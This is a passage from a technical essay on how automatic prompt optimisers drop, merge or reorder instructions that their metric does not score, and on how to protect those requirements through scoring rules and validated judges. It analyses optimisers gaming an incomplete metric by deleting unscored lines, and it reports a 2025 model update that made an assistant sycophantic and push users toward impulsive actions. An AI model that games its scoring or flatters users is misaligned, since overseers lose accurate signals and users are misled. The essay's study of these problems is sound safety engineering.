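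Repeating the optimisation several times for the same model would help to show whether a dropped instruction had no effect on the score or lowered it. An instruction with no effect should disappear in some runs and survive in others, while one that lowers the score should disappear in most runs.

### Lines that cost score

Yang and colleagues ran something close to this test. One of their optimisers leaves the wording alone and only decides which of a prompt's 19 requirements to include. They call it Bayesian, because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose which combination to try next. They ran it on 20 code-explanation prompts with one set of training examples, then again with a different set. To compare the two selections $A$ and $B$ for each prompt, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of requirements in both selections divided by the number in at least one:

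$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average was 0.754. Two random selections of about half the lines would score around 0.3, so most of these deletions were systematic.

Across all tasks, the optimiser left out 52.8% of the requirements, and average compliance rose by 3.8 points. It left out 77.0% of the format requirements, probably because models often follow these without being told. The score counted every requirement, whether or not the prompt mentioned it, so removing about half the lines improved compliance with the full list. This means that some lines lowered the score more than they raised it. The optimiser has even less reason to keep an unscored line, which can only lower the score.

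Lines can do such harm because they compete for the model's attention. When Yang and colleagues gave two models one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements together, compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. The loss varied widely between requirements. GPT-4o's compliance with the requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, although nothing else in the prompt obviously conflicts with it.

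GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are from 2024, and newer models may cope better. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, compliance fell from 95.0% to 78.5%. Yang and colleagues report that their main results also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025, but it is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Some requirements also conflict with each other. Yang and colleagues counted a conflict when adding one requirement lowered compliance with another by more than 5%, and they found conflicts in 11.4% of pairs. For example, compliance with the requirement to make code explanations accessible to beginners fell when the prompt also asked for a description of error handling or of the libraries the code needs. The largest drop was 41.1%.

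If the same rate applied to a production prompt with 20 requirements, and the metric scored only one of them, about two of the other 19 would conflict with the scored requirement. An optimiser would raise its score by removing them. The estimate is rough because the study's prompts contained runs of neighbouring requirements from a fixed list. Neighbours usually appeared together, so a drop blamed on one may be due to another.

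Instructions about style can affect the answer too. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added a single instruction to each of 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. GPT-4o then compared the replies with and without the instruction, side by side, and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. These are the changes in that rating for four instructions that a company might plausibly use:

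| Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Use a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Skip the opening pleasantries | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Use hedged, legally cautious wording | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The plain-language result is the hardest to interpret, because simple wording may itself limit how much detail a reply can give. More surprisingly, Qwen's replies shrank from 448 words to 113 on average with the instruction to skip pleasantries, which applies only to the first few words.

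The researchers also tested seven models with trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas, and thoroughness fell by 17% to 48%, as scored by the same judge. Ten human raters confirmed the pattern for three of the models. The models could still write full answers under these restrictions, since they kept 59% to 96% of the original length when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit. Six of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and the other was GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

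The JSON line may already reduce accuracy less than it once did. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that structured formats such as JSON lowered reasoning accuracy by 10% to 15%. They also cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, in which closed models largely avoided this loss.

Whether an optimiser reacts to a loss of thoroughness depends on the metric. The travel agency's metric checks one fact per reply, which a short reply can contain as easily as a long one. A language model judge is more likely to register the loss, especially if it sees two replies together. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found an average drop of 3.5% when a judge rated Llama's replies one at a time, and 23.4% when the same judge compared them in pairs. An optimiser like PrefPO, which chooses between the outputs of two prompts, may therefore be more likely to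 remove a line about tone than an optimiser that rates each output separately.

Extra instructions can lower a prompt's score. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes an experiment with a DeepSeek reasoning model and 500 questions from HotpotQA. The metric was F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. A one-line prompt scored 2.1 points higher than a detailed, hand-written one, a statistically significant difference. An optimiser that started from the detailed prompt could have raised the score by deleting parts of it.

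### What individual edits do to the score

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for the types of edit that go with higher or lower scores. They collected optimisation logs for five models and 11 benchmarks and paired each prompt with its next version. Their main analysis uses 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2. A program searched each new version for inserted phrases of at least four tokens and sorted them into types. "Meta-instructions" contained wording such as "make sure to", "do not" or "ensure", and "clarity constraints" contained words such as "concisely" or "avoid".

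For each type, they compared the average change in accuracy between pairs with the insertion and pairs without it:

$$\hat{d} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \bar{Y}_{g} = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i \in g} w_i}$$

$Y_i$ is the change in accuracy for pair $i$, and $\bar{Y}_g$ is its weighted average over group $g$, either the pairs with the insertion or the pairs without it. The weight $w_i$ is needed because optimisers don't insert phrases at random. For example, if prompts of a certain length rarely receive a meta-instruction, the few that do get more weight, which makes the two groups more alike.

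Two results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Edits that inserted meta-instructions did 10.3 points worse than other edits on maths, and edits that inserted clarity constraints did 8.3 points worse on logic. These results matter for unscored requirements because many of them, such as "never promise a refund" and "use plain English", use similar wording.

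These results do not show that deleting such lines raises the score by ten points. Gong and Wen point out that optimisers tend to add warnings to prompts that are already scoring poorly, and that one edit often changes several things at once. Most of the maths result comes from MultiArith, where the unweighted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K, the other maths benchmark. Starting accuracy in maths also averaged 97%, which left much more room to fall than to rise, though across all tasks they found only a weak link between room for improvement and gains. This part of the analysis covers only insertions, and removing an old instruction that the model has been following may have a different effect from adding a new one.

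### Losses too rare to show up

A metric that does check a requirement can still miss its loss. Let $p$ be the chance that one randomly chosen example shows a violation. The chance that $N$ independent examples all fail to show one is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of seeing at least one is $1 - (1-p)^N$. If we want this to be at least $s$, then

$$(1-p)^N \le 1 - s$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of examples needed:

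$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Yang and colleagues use this formula for a developer who reads outputs by hand, but it applies equally to a program that scores them. They split $p$ into three factors: the chance that the requirement applies to an input, the chance that the output then breaks it, and the chance that the developer notices. In their example, a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model breaks it in half of those cases, and the developer notices every time, so $p = 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.1$. For a 95% chance of seeing a violation, the formula gives 28.4, so the developer needs 29 examples.

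The visa reminder could easily apply to fewer questions. Suppose 5% of questions involve a trip abroad and, without the instruction, half the replies to those questions omit the reminder. The loss would then be visible on 2.5% of inputs. With 30 examples, the number Yang and colleagues gave their optimisers, the chance of seeing no violation is $0.975^{30} \approx 0.47$. The developer would need 119 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

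The next table shows the chance that a loss leaves no trace for several numbers of examples.

| Examples | Loss visible on 10% of inputs | Loss visible on 2.5% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (GEPA's default feedback batch) | 73% | 93% |
| 30 (Yang and colleagues' training set) | 4% | 47% |
| 35 (MIPROv2's default trial) | 3% | 41% |
| 200 (the travel agency's development set) | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

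If the metric doesn't check the requirement at all, $p$ is zero and no number of examples is enough.

The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of real inputs. Developers often choose typical questions, so conditional requirements apply even less often in the development set than in use. They can also choose more examples where these requirements apply. If half of the examples involved a trip abroad, $p$ would rise to 25% and 11 examples would be enough.

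Even when a violation appears, the optimiser may still accept the rewrite, because it compares average scores. Suppose the agency's metric gives a point only if the fare is right and any necessary visa reminder is included. With 30 examples, one missing reminder lowers the score by 3.3 percentage points, and one more correct fare raises it by the same amount, so a rewrite that fixes two fares and loses one reminder scores higher overall. If the metric averages over many requirements, a single missing reminder lowers the score even less.

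Small samples can also make a harmful edit look helpful. The DeepSeek experiment included another optimiser, SkillOpt, which accepted one of its 20 proposed edits because F1 rose by 0.8 points on the examples used for selection. The edit told the model to include qualifiers and other attached phrases in its answers. On the 500 test questions, F1 fell by 6.2 points, and the share of replies in the required format fell from 97.2% to 86.8%. SkillOpt's acceptance rule used only F1, so the format requirement was not scored.

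### Theories of incomplete objectives

Economists studied incomplete measures of performance long before prompt optimisers existed. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, higher pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on skills the test doesn't cover. In such cases, the best contract may have weak incentives or just a fixed wage.

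Requirements in a prompt compete like the tasks in this theory to the extent that they crowd each other out. Workers in the theory also do some unmeasured work without extra pay, which parallels the default behaviour of language models. But unlike a worker, who decides how to divide their effort, a proposer has no wage and no effort to save. The theory's advice to weaken the incentive would mean stopping the optimisation earlier, which would limit the damage but give up some of the gain.

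*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model in which a person values several attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so the system can always free resources for the attributes in its objective by reducing the others. The paper proves that if the system improves its objective as far as it can, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

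This is too pessimistic for most prompts. Being polite doesn't usually make a fare less accurate, and almost nine in ten of the pairs that Yang and colleagues tested showed no clear conflict. Optimisers also stop after a limited number of rounds, well before the extreme that the proof considers. The result is more relevant to requirements that compete with the score, such as a strict length limit when the metric rewards detail. Under the theory, more optimisation should make the loss worse in those cases.

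Neither theory explains why a line would disappear when keeping it does not lower the score. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker has no reason to neglect a task that takes no time away from paid work. Scoring likewise gives no reason to drop such a line, but a proposer can still fail to copy it.

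## What the model does once an instruction is dropped, merged or moved

The harm from dropping an instruction depends on what the model does without it, and on whether the model will still behave that way after the next prompt rewrite or model update.

### Dropping a line

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet a requirement that the prompt leaves out. They wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They tested the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. Compliance with a requirement was 22.6 points lower on average when the prompt didn't state it, and the largest fall was 93.1 points.

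The average is a poor guide to any single line. In 41.1% of cases, at least 98% of the outputs met a requirement that the prompt never mentioned, so stating it could add almost nothing. For the average to reach 22.6, the remaining cases must lose about 38 points each. The split depends partly on the type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Cases with at least 98% compliance when unstated |
|---|---|
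| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From GPT-4o's list of possible failures | 40.0% |
| From faults in smaller models' outputs | 21.5% |

The figure for existing prompts suggests that developers write many lines the model doesn't need. But only 14.3% of the lines in those prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list, and models rarely guess conditional requirements. The 22.9% is probably too high as well, because the checks counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it didn't apply.

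The format figure rests on only five requirements, all conventions that many tasks share, such as avoiding special characters. It therefore offers limited reassurance about the agency's JSON line, which names two specific keys, "answer" and "sources". A model can't guess those names, however well it formats text in general.

Stronger models guessed more. o3-mini reached 98% in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama, and current models may do better. The rate also varied by task and was only 25.1% overall for health advice and lesson planning.

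Sometimes the behaviour survives because another line repeats the instruction. *Beyond Recall* (2026) tested this on written descriptions of people's behaviour, which a model used to personalise its answers. In 16 cases, the researchers replaced the sentence that seemed most relevant with neutral text of the same length. This had no clear effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers suspect that other sentences repeated the same information. With so few cases, and some variation between repeated runs, the test could have missed a modest effect. If two lines of a prompt both require JSON, for example, the behaviour may disappear only when a later rewrite removes the last copy.

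### After the next rewrite or update

A model's default behaviour also depends on the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of compliance across prompts averaged 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Conflicts between requirements caused much of the variation for stated requirements. When the researchers excluded conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but only to 7.9 or 7.1 for unstated ones (the paper gives both figures).

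When an optimiser keeps rewriting a prompt, dropping an instruction in one round can have no visible effect until a later round. For example, the second round might drop the currency line, and a check of the outputs might show that the model still writes "420 euros". If the proposer then adds "answer as briefly as possible" in the fifth round, the replies might shrink to "420", even though the currency line had been missing since the second round.

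Model updates carry a similar risk. Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions each of GPT-4o (May, August and November) and Llama 3 70B. Most changes were improvements or smaller than one point, but compliance fell in 22.9% of cases. Among unstated requirements, 5.9% lost more than 20 points in an update, almost twice the rate for stated ones. On the two further tasks, the rates were 4.3% and 2.3%.

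These percentages apply to each missing line, so the overall risk grows with the number of lines dropped. If an optimiser has dropped five lines and each has a 5.9% chance of such a fall, the chance of at least one fall is $1 - 0.941^5 \approx 26\%$. At 3%, roughly the rate for stated requirements, it would be 14%. Both figures assume that the lines fail independently.

A model's behaviour can change abruptly between versions. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer who had deleted "make the key information easy to skim" in June 2024, because the model did it anyway, would have had to put the line back a few months later.

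A model's default tone can change too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. No prompt optimiser was involved, but a travel assistant whose prompt had lost a line such as "don't push customers to book" would have been more exposed to this change than one that kept it.

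The update figures all come from 2024 models, and a product in late 2026 would run on much newer ones. A 2026 study of coding tasks, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, supports the finding that models are less consistent about things a prompt leaves out. When task descriptions left out details, the models' solutions to the same task became 2.79 times as inconsistent on average.

However, on a large share of the incomplete tasks, the models interpreted the task the same way every time. This makes a common test for missing instructions unreliable. A developer might run the new prompt ten times on the same question and look for disagreement, assuming that a model without guidance will vary its answers. If all ten replies give the fare as "420", the test finds nothing wrong, even though every reply omits the currency.

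### Moving and rewording a line

The order of instructions can affect compliance even when every line is kept word for word. *Order Matters* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) attached ten different sets of seven constraints to each of 200 writing tasks and arranged each set in 12 orders, which gave 24,000 prompts. The constraints were of types that a program can check, such as the language of the reply, its length, or a ban on commas.

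The researchers first measured how often a model met each type of constraint and treated the types it missed most as the hardest. They then scored each order by how close it came to running from hardest to easiest:

$$\text{CDDI} = \frac{N_{\text{con}} - N_{\text{dis}}}{N_{\text{pair}}}$$

$N_{\text{pair}}$ is the number of pairs of constraints in the prompt, $N_{\text{con}}$ is the number of pairs with the harder constraint first, and $N_{\text{dis}}$ is the number with the easier one first. The score is 1 when the constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. For example, a prompt with a medium, a hard and an easy constraint, in that order, has two pairs with the harder constraint first and one with the easier one first, so it scores $(2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$.

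Most of the six models did better with the hard constraints first. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it received all seven constraints at once:

| Type of constraint | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the reply | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| No commas | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Required keywords and letters | 68.6% | 77.2% |
| Fixed ending or quotation marks | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 81.2% | 74.6% |
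| All constraints | 53.3% | 61.0% |

Part of this may be an advantage of coming early. The language and comma constraints are hard for this model, so the better order moves them to the front. The postscript is easy, so it moves to the back, where it does worse. But the keyword constraints still gained despite being fairly easy, so position can't explain everything. Zeng and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the reply, and found that the constraints had the most influence when the hardest came first.

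The losses matter more to a reviewer than the average gain. An optimiser that sorted the lines this way would raise average compliance by almost eight points and lower compliance with the postscript by almost seven. If the target metric didn't check for postscripts, the new order would look like a pure improvement.

All six models in this study date from 2023 or 2024, and other studies disagree about which positions are best. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, where models had to use every word from a list, GPT-4 used the early words more often and Llama 3 8B the late ones. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with a simple advantage for early instructions in that model. In IFScale, another benchmark of required words, models made errors about equally often at the start and end of short lists. At 150 to 200 instructions, they did noticeably worse on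 the last third of the list, but the gap closed again at still higher numbers. The agency's six lines would fall in the range where IFScale shows little effect of order. But IFScale's instructions are all of one kind, while a real prompt mixes easy and hard ones, as Zeng and colleagues' prompts did.

An instruction can also move between the system prompt, which the developer writes, and the user's message. This could happen when a developer copies optimised text into a different slot in the product. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested the same block of 160 rules in both places. Moving the rules to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. For Gemini Flash, the estimated number of rules at which compliance breaks down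 fell from about 82 to 46, though a production prompt with 20 rules is well below either number. The results show that a placement chosen for one model may be wrong for its replacement.

Rewording an instruction can lower compliance as much as moving it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) gave models several versions of an instruction that asked for an exact count. One version with the word "avoid" did 20.5 points worse than a plain positive instruction, but another "avoid" version did about as well as the positive one. To find out why, the researchers kept the instruction positive and changed only its length or layout, on nine models. Making the instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and putting its target later lowered it by 18.2. A reviewer who compared the prompts by meaning would have labelled each of these changes "reworded" and not examined it further.

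Exact counts are difficult for models, so ordinary instructions may be less sensitive to wording, but wording still affects them. Kutomanov cites a study by Dong and colleagues that gave models close variants of the same request, including paraphrases and versions with a distracting addition, and gave credit only if a model followed all of them. Even GPT-5, the most robust model in the test, scored 18.3% lower than under the usual evaluation. Some drop is inevitable under this rule, because a model has to succeed several times instead of once.

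### Merging two lines

No one appears to have measured the effect of merging by itself. A clean experiment would give a model the same requirements in the same order, once on separate lines and once in a single sentence, with the wording as similar as possible, and compare how often it met each one. Yang and colleagues' optimised prompts don't provide this comparison because COPRO-R merged, reordered and dropped lines in the same rewrite, so the merges may have contributed to the rise in compliance or worked against it.

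Mao and Chen (2026) came close to running the experiment in *IFHierBench*. Their benchmark has 600 prompts with requirements for a whole reply, its sections and the fields inside those sections. To make the prompts read naturally, a program merged compatible requirements, such as combining two sentences about a headline into one that required two keywords and a maximum of 60 characters. When a suitable template existed, the program merged the requirements with a probability of 0.8, so about one in five such combinations stayed separate at random. Mao and Chen don't report how the merged and separate versions compared. Someone could check this from their prompts and the models' replies, although no prompt appears in both forms.

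So far, the evidence on merging is indirect. A merged sentence is usually longer than either original, and it places one of the requirements later. Both changes lowered compliance in the study of exact counts. But merging also shortens the whole list, which may reduce crowding.

Merging can also change which part of the output a requirement covers. In the code prompt, the requirement to be accessible to beginners applied to the whole explanation before merging and to the variables afterwards. Mao and Chen's results suggest that requirements on parts of a reply are harder to follow. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 86.7% of the prompts without nested parts, but in only 49.3% of those with one level of nesting. The change of scope doesn't explain the whole fall, however, because the two groups of prompts contain different requirements, and if a model gets the outer structure wrong, the benchmark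 counts everything inside it as wrong too.

There is little published evidence, so a developer who needs the model to follow both halves of a merged instruction can test the merge on their own prompt. The test needs two versions of the prompt that differ only in the merge, a set of inputs to which both requirements apply, and a separate count of violations for each requirement. A single total would hide a case where the model meets the first requirement more often and the second less often.

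### When deletion helps

Some lines are better left out. Many repeat what the model does by default, and Yang and colleagues' Bayesian optimiser raised average compliance by leaving out about half of them. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 failed a programming problem from LiveCodeBench but passed when a constraint was missing from the description. In one kind of failure, a line about the range of input values led the model to read its input in the wrong format. In nine of the cases, a bound led the model to write an optimised solution with a bug, and without the bound it wrote a simpler program that worked.

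These 54 are all cases where deletion helped, so they don't show its net effect. Many of the deleted constraints described the input, such as how large a number could be. A program that handles every number correctly loses nothing when the description no longer mentions the maximum. But "Never promise a refund" restricts the output, and an agency can't tell from a higher score on fares whether the model still follows it.

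Anthropic's 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, shows how a prompt change can pass its tests and still do damage. The company added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April.

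After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. The method resembles PMPO's masking but uses several measures of success instead of one.

Anthropic doesn't mention a prompt optimiser, and the change added a line rather than dropping one. The complaints don't measure the line's effect, because two other changes had affected the product in the same period. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have shown a smaller effect.

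Removing the line was the right decision, so the case gives some support to deletion, but the decision depended heavily on the choice of tests. An optimiser that scored only brevity would have kept the line, and one that scored only the broader coding evaluation would probably have dropped it, along with any other line that made replies shorter.

### Ranking the lines to protect

A developer with 100 requirements can't study every one this closely, and many of them don't need it. A rough estimate of what each loss would cost is enough to decide where to begin. For 10,000 conversations, it is

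$$\text{cost} = n\,(c - u)\,s$$

Here $n$ is the number of conversations to which the requirement applies, and $s$ is the loss from one failure. In those conversations, $c$ is the share of replies that meet the requirement when the line is in the prompt, and $u$ is the share that meet it when the line is absent. The formula accounts for severity, rarity and what the model does without the line. Because that default behaviour can be unstable, the developer can calculate the loss again using the lowest $u$ found across recent versions of the model and a few versions of the prompt.

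The next table applies this to four travel requirements from Yang and colleagues' list. All the numbers are invented, and the harm from one failure is relative to the harm from a reply with the wrong tone.

| Line | $n$ | $c$ | $u$ now | Lowest $u$ | $s$ | Cost now | Cost at lowest $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention visa requirements | 500 | 95% | 50% | 40% | 50 | 11,250 | 13,750 |
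| Don't handle bookings or payments | 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 88% | 20 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Give safety advice to people travelling alone | 200 | 95% | 60% | 30% | 20 | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Be friendly, casual and enthusiastic | 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 1 | 200 | 400 |

The visa line comes first. It would fall behind the booking line only if the agency rated the harm from a missing reminder below 8 instead of at 50. The tone line applies to every conversation but comes last, because the model mostly has the right tone without it and a lapse does little harm.

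Of the middle two lines, the booking line is currently worth slightly more than the safety advice. But the model's compliance with the safety advice is much less stable when the prompt omits it, and when that compliance is at its lowest, dropping the safety advice does more harm than dropping the booking line. There is some evidence for this instability, since Yang and colleagues single out the safety advice as a requirement whose compliance varied widely between prompts that didn't state it.

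The value of $u$ has to be measured. Style requirements were among those the models guessed least often in the study, so even the 97% for tone could be optimistic. The test needs inputs to which the requirement applies, including some demanding ones. In an experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, models followed format requirements less often when they had a harder task at the same time. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for requirements about the end of the reply, and hardly fell for prohibitions. The model may therefore omit a visa reminder from the last sentence more often than it breaks the ban on bookings, even when both instructions are in the prompt.

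Losing an instruction that rarely applies does less harm per 10,000 conversations, but the loss takes longer to discover. Suppose customers complain about one in 20 failures of either kind. With the current defaults, losing the visa line causes 225 extra failures per 10,000 conversations, so the first complaint arrives after about 890 conversations on average. Losing the safety line causes 70, so the first complaint takes about 2,900. By then, each loss has caused about 20 failures. If the agency would find out only through complaints, the harm from a single failure matters more than how often the line applies.

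## Putting the requirements into the score

An optimiser can't use a ranking of important lines until the target metric measures the requirements behind them. Measuring the requirements takes a list of them, a check for each, evidence that the checks work, and a rule that turns the results into a score.

### Collecting the requirements

A reviewer can start the list by splitting the original prompt into single requirements, but the prompt probably won't supply all of them. The largest source of requirements for Yang and colleagues was faults in models' outputs (41.7%), followed by existing prompts (35%). The travel agency could find such faults in customer complaints and in replies that its staff had to correct.

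People who know the product can then add to the list and say which requirements matter. Each of the researchers' annotators could pick up to ten requirements and give reasons. One vote was enough to select a requirement, because people in different roles have different priorities. A majority vote would be risky at the agency too. The programmer knows that the website parses the JSON object, and the complaints team knows why the refund rule exists. Each might vote against the other's line.

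The wording of each requirement has to allow a yes-or-no answer. In their instructions to GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues give examples of bad requirements: "interesting" is subjective, "helpful and harmless" is too general, and a demand for examples in under 280 characters combines two requirements. The agency's "be polite" is also fairly subjective, so it might become "don't blame the customer" and "don't use sarcasm".

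The list of requirements should stay fixed while the optimiser runs. Some metrics ask a model how well an output follows the prompt. If the model checks the output against the candidate prompt, the optimiser can raise the score by deleting any instruction that outputs often break.

### Writing a check for each one

Code is the better choice where it works, because it is cheap and gives the same verdict every time. Other requirements need a language model as a judge. The agency's checks might look like this:

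| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| One JSON object with two named keys | Code parses the whole reply exactly as the website does |
| Every price has its currency | Code looks for amounts with no currency beside them |
| No promise of a refund | A judge looks for a sentence that commits the agency to paying money back |
| Visa reminder if the trip crosses a border | A person labels the questions about foreign trips in advance, and a judge looks for the reminder in those replies |
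| No sarcasm | A judge reads the reply |

Yang and colleagues also automated writing their checks. The model o3-mini wrote the scripts and the judge's plans, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini carried out the plans. One requirement was to show how to use the key classes in a piece of code, if it has any. Under the plan for this requirement, the judge first looks for key classes and stops if there are none. Otherwise, it checks that the explanation identifies them, looks for a concrete example of each, and gives a verdict.

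Their rule of counting a requirement as met when it doesn't apply is a poor one for a score. Suppose 5% of the agency's questions involve a foreign trip and a rewrite removes every visa reminder. Compliance would fall only from 100% to 95%, which is a quarter of a point in an average over 20 requirements. It is better to let the check return "does not apply" and leave those outputs out:

$$c_j(\rho) = \frac{\text{outputs under prompt } \rho \text{ that meet requirement } j}{\text{outputs under prompt } \rho \text{ to which requirement } j \text{ applies}}$$

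Compliance $c_j$ then falls from 100% to zero, and the average loses five points. The drawback is that only ten of the 200 questions would involve a foreign trip, so each missing reminder moves $c_j$ by ten points. This is another reason to add more such questions.

Checking outputs can take more calls than generating them. Each optimiser in the study produced 16,200 outputs, and scoring them took 324,000 calls, or 20 per output.

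### Validating the judge

A person has to compare the judge's verdicts with their own. Yang and colleagues reported 95.6% agreement on a sample of up to ten "met" and ten "broken" verdicts per requirement. Their single annotator could see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement. The standard deviation was eight points, presumably across requirements, so some checks were probably much less reliable than the average.

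A judge can have high agreement on such a sample and still miss most violations. Suppose the judge passes 950 of 1,000 outputs and fails 50. A developer reads ten verdicts of each kind and finds one mistake, a pass that should have been a fail, so agreement is 95%. But if a tenth of the 950 passes are wrong, the judge has missed 95 violations and found 50, or only about a third of them. One mistake in ten is also a very rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

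The developer should therefore read many more "met" verdicts than "broken" ones. By the earlier formula for rare losses, the developer would have to check 299 "met" verdicts and find them all correct to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are wrong. A quicker test is to take 30 good replies, delete the visa reminder from each and count how many the judge marks "broken". This tests only violations the developer thought of, so it should supplement the reading.

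If two people disagree about a verdict, or the judge gives a different one on a rerun, the requirement itself may be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues suggest using such cases to improve the wording. They also warn that judges may favour outputs from their own model family.

The judge needs to be validated again on the outputs of the optimised prompt. An optimiser selects for whatever the judge passes, including outputs passed by mistake, so a judge that was accurate on the old outputs may be less accurate on the new ones.

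### Combining the checks

The simplest combined score is the average of the $m$ compliance rates:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(\rho) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j(\rho)$$

An average score can rise even when compliance with one requirement falls sharply. Suppose the agency has 20 requirements. A rewrite lowers compliance with the visa reminder from 95% to 45% and raises compliance with each of the other 19 by three points, from 80% to 83%. The fall lowers the average by $50/20 = 2.5$ points and the rises add $19 \times 3/20 = 2.85$. The score goes up by 0.35 points, so the optimiser ranks the rewrite higher, even though more than half the travellers who need the reminder now don't get it.

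Other ways of combining the checks treat the same rewrite differently:

| Rule | Result for this rewrite | When the rule would miss a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Score rises by 0.35 points | The other gains add up to more than the loss |
| Weighted sum, with double weight on the visa line | Score falls by 2.0 points | The visa line falls by 28 points or less |
| Minimum | Score falls from 80% to 45% | Another requirement is already lower |
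| Hard limit of 90% on the visa line | Rewrite is ineligible | The visa line falls but stays at 90% or above |
| Pareto front | Both prompts stay available | Someone picks the rewrite |

**A weighted sum** replaces the plain average with $\sum_j w_j c_j / \sum_j w_j$, where a larger weight $w_j$ makes a requirement count for more. Each weight can be the number of conversations the requirement affects multiplied by the harm from one failure, as estimated in the last section. With the invented figures there, the visa line has a weight of 25,000 and the friendly tone 10,000, so a 2.5-point rise in friendliness offsets a one-point fall in visa reminders. The agency may accept that trade for small changes, but the formula applies the same ratio to large ones.

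Multiplying the compliance rates is a related method. In the example, the product falls by about 5%, so the optimiser would reject the rewrite. If the other requirements rose by four points instead of three, the product would go up by 20% and the optimiser would accept the rewrite.

**The minimum** scores a prompt by its worst requirement. It works in the example because the visa line becomes the worst. But if the prompt also had a word limit that the model often broke, and compliance with it rose from 40% to 43%, the minimum would rise too, despite the visa line's drop. Scoring by the worst change since the original prompt fixes this, because the rewrite would then score −50. The rule needs some tolerance, though, because the worst of 20 changes will usually be slightly negative by chance.

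**Hard limits** keep the main score separate and exclude any prompt that falls below a threshold:

$$\rho^{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\rho}\ A(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j(\rho) \ge \tau_j \ \text{ for every protected requirement } j$$

$A(\rho)$ is the accuracy of the answers and $\tau_j$ is the lowest acceptable compliance with requirement $j$. This limit suits the few requirements at the top of the cost ranking, and a weighted sum can cover the rest. The limit applies to average compliance, so individual replies can still break the requirement. A gate that sets the score to zero after any violation is stricter.

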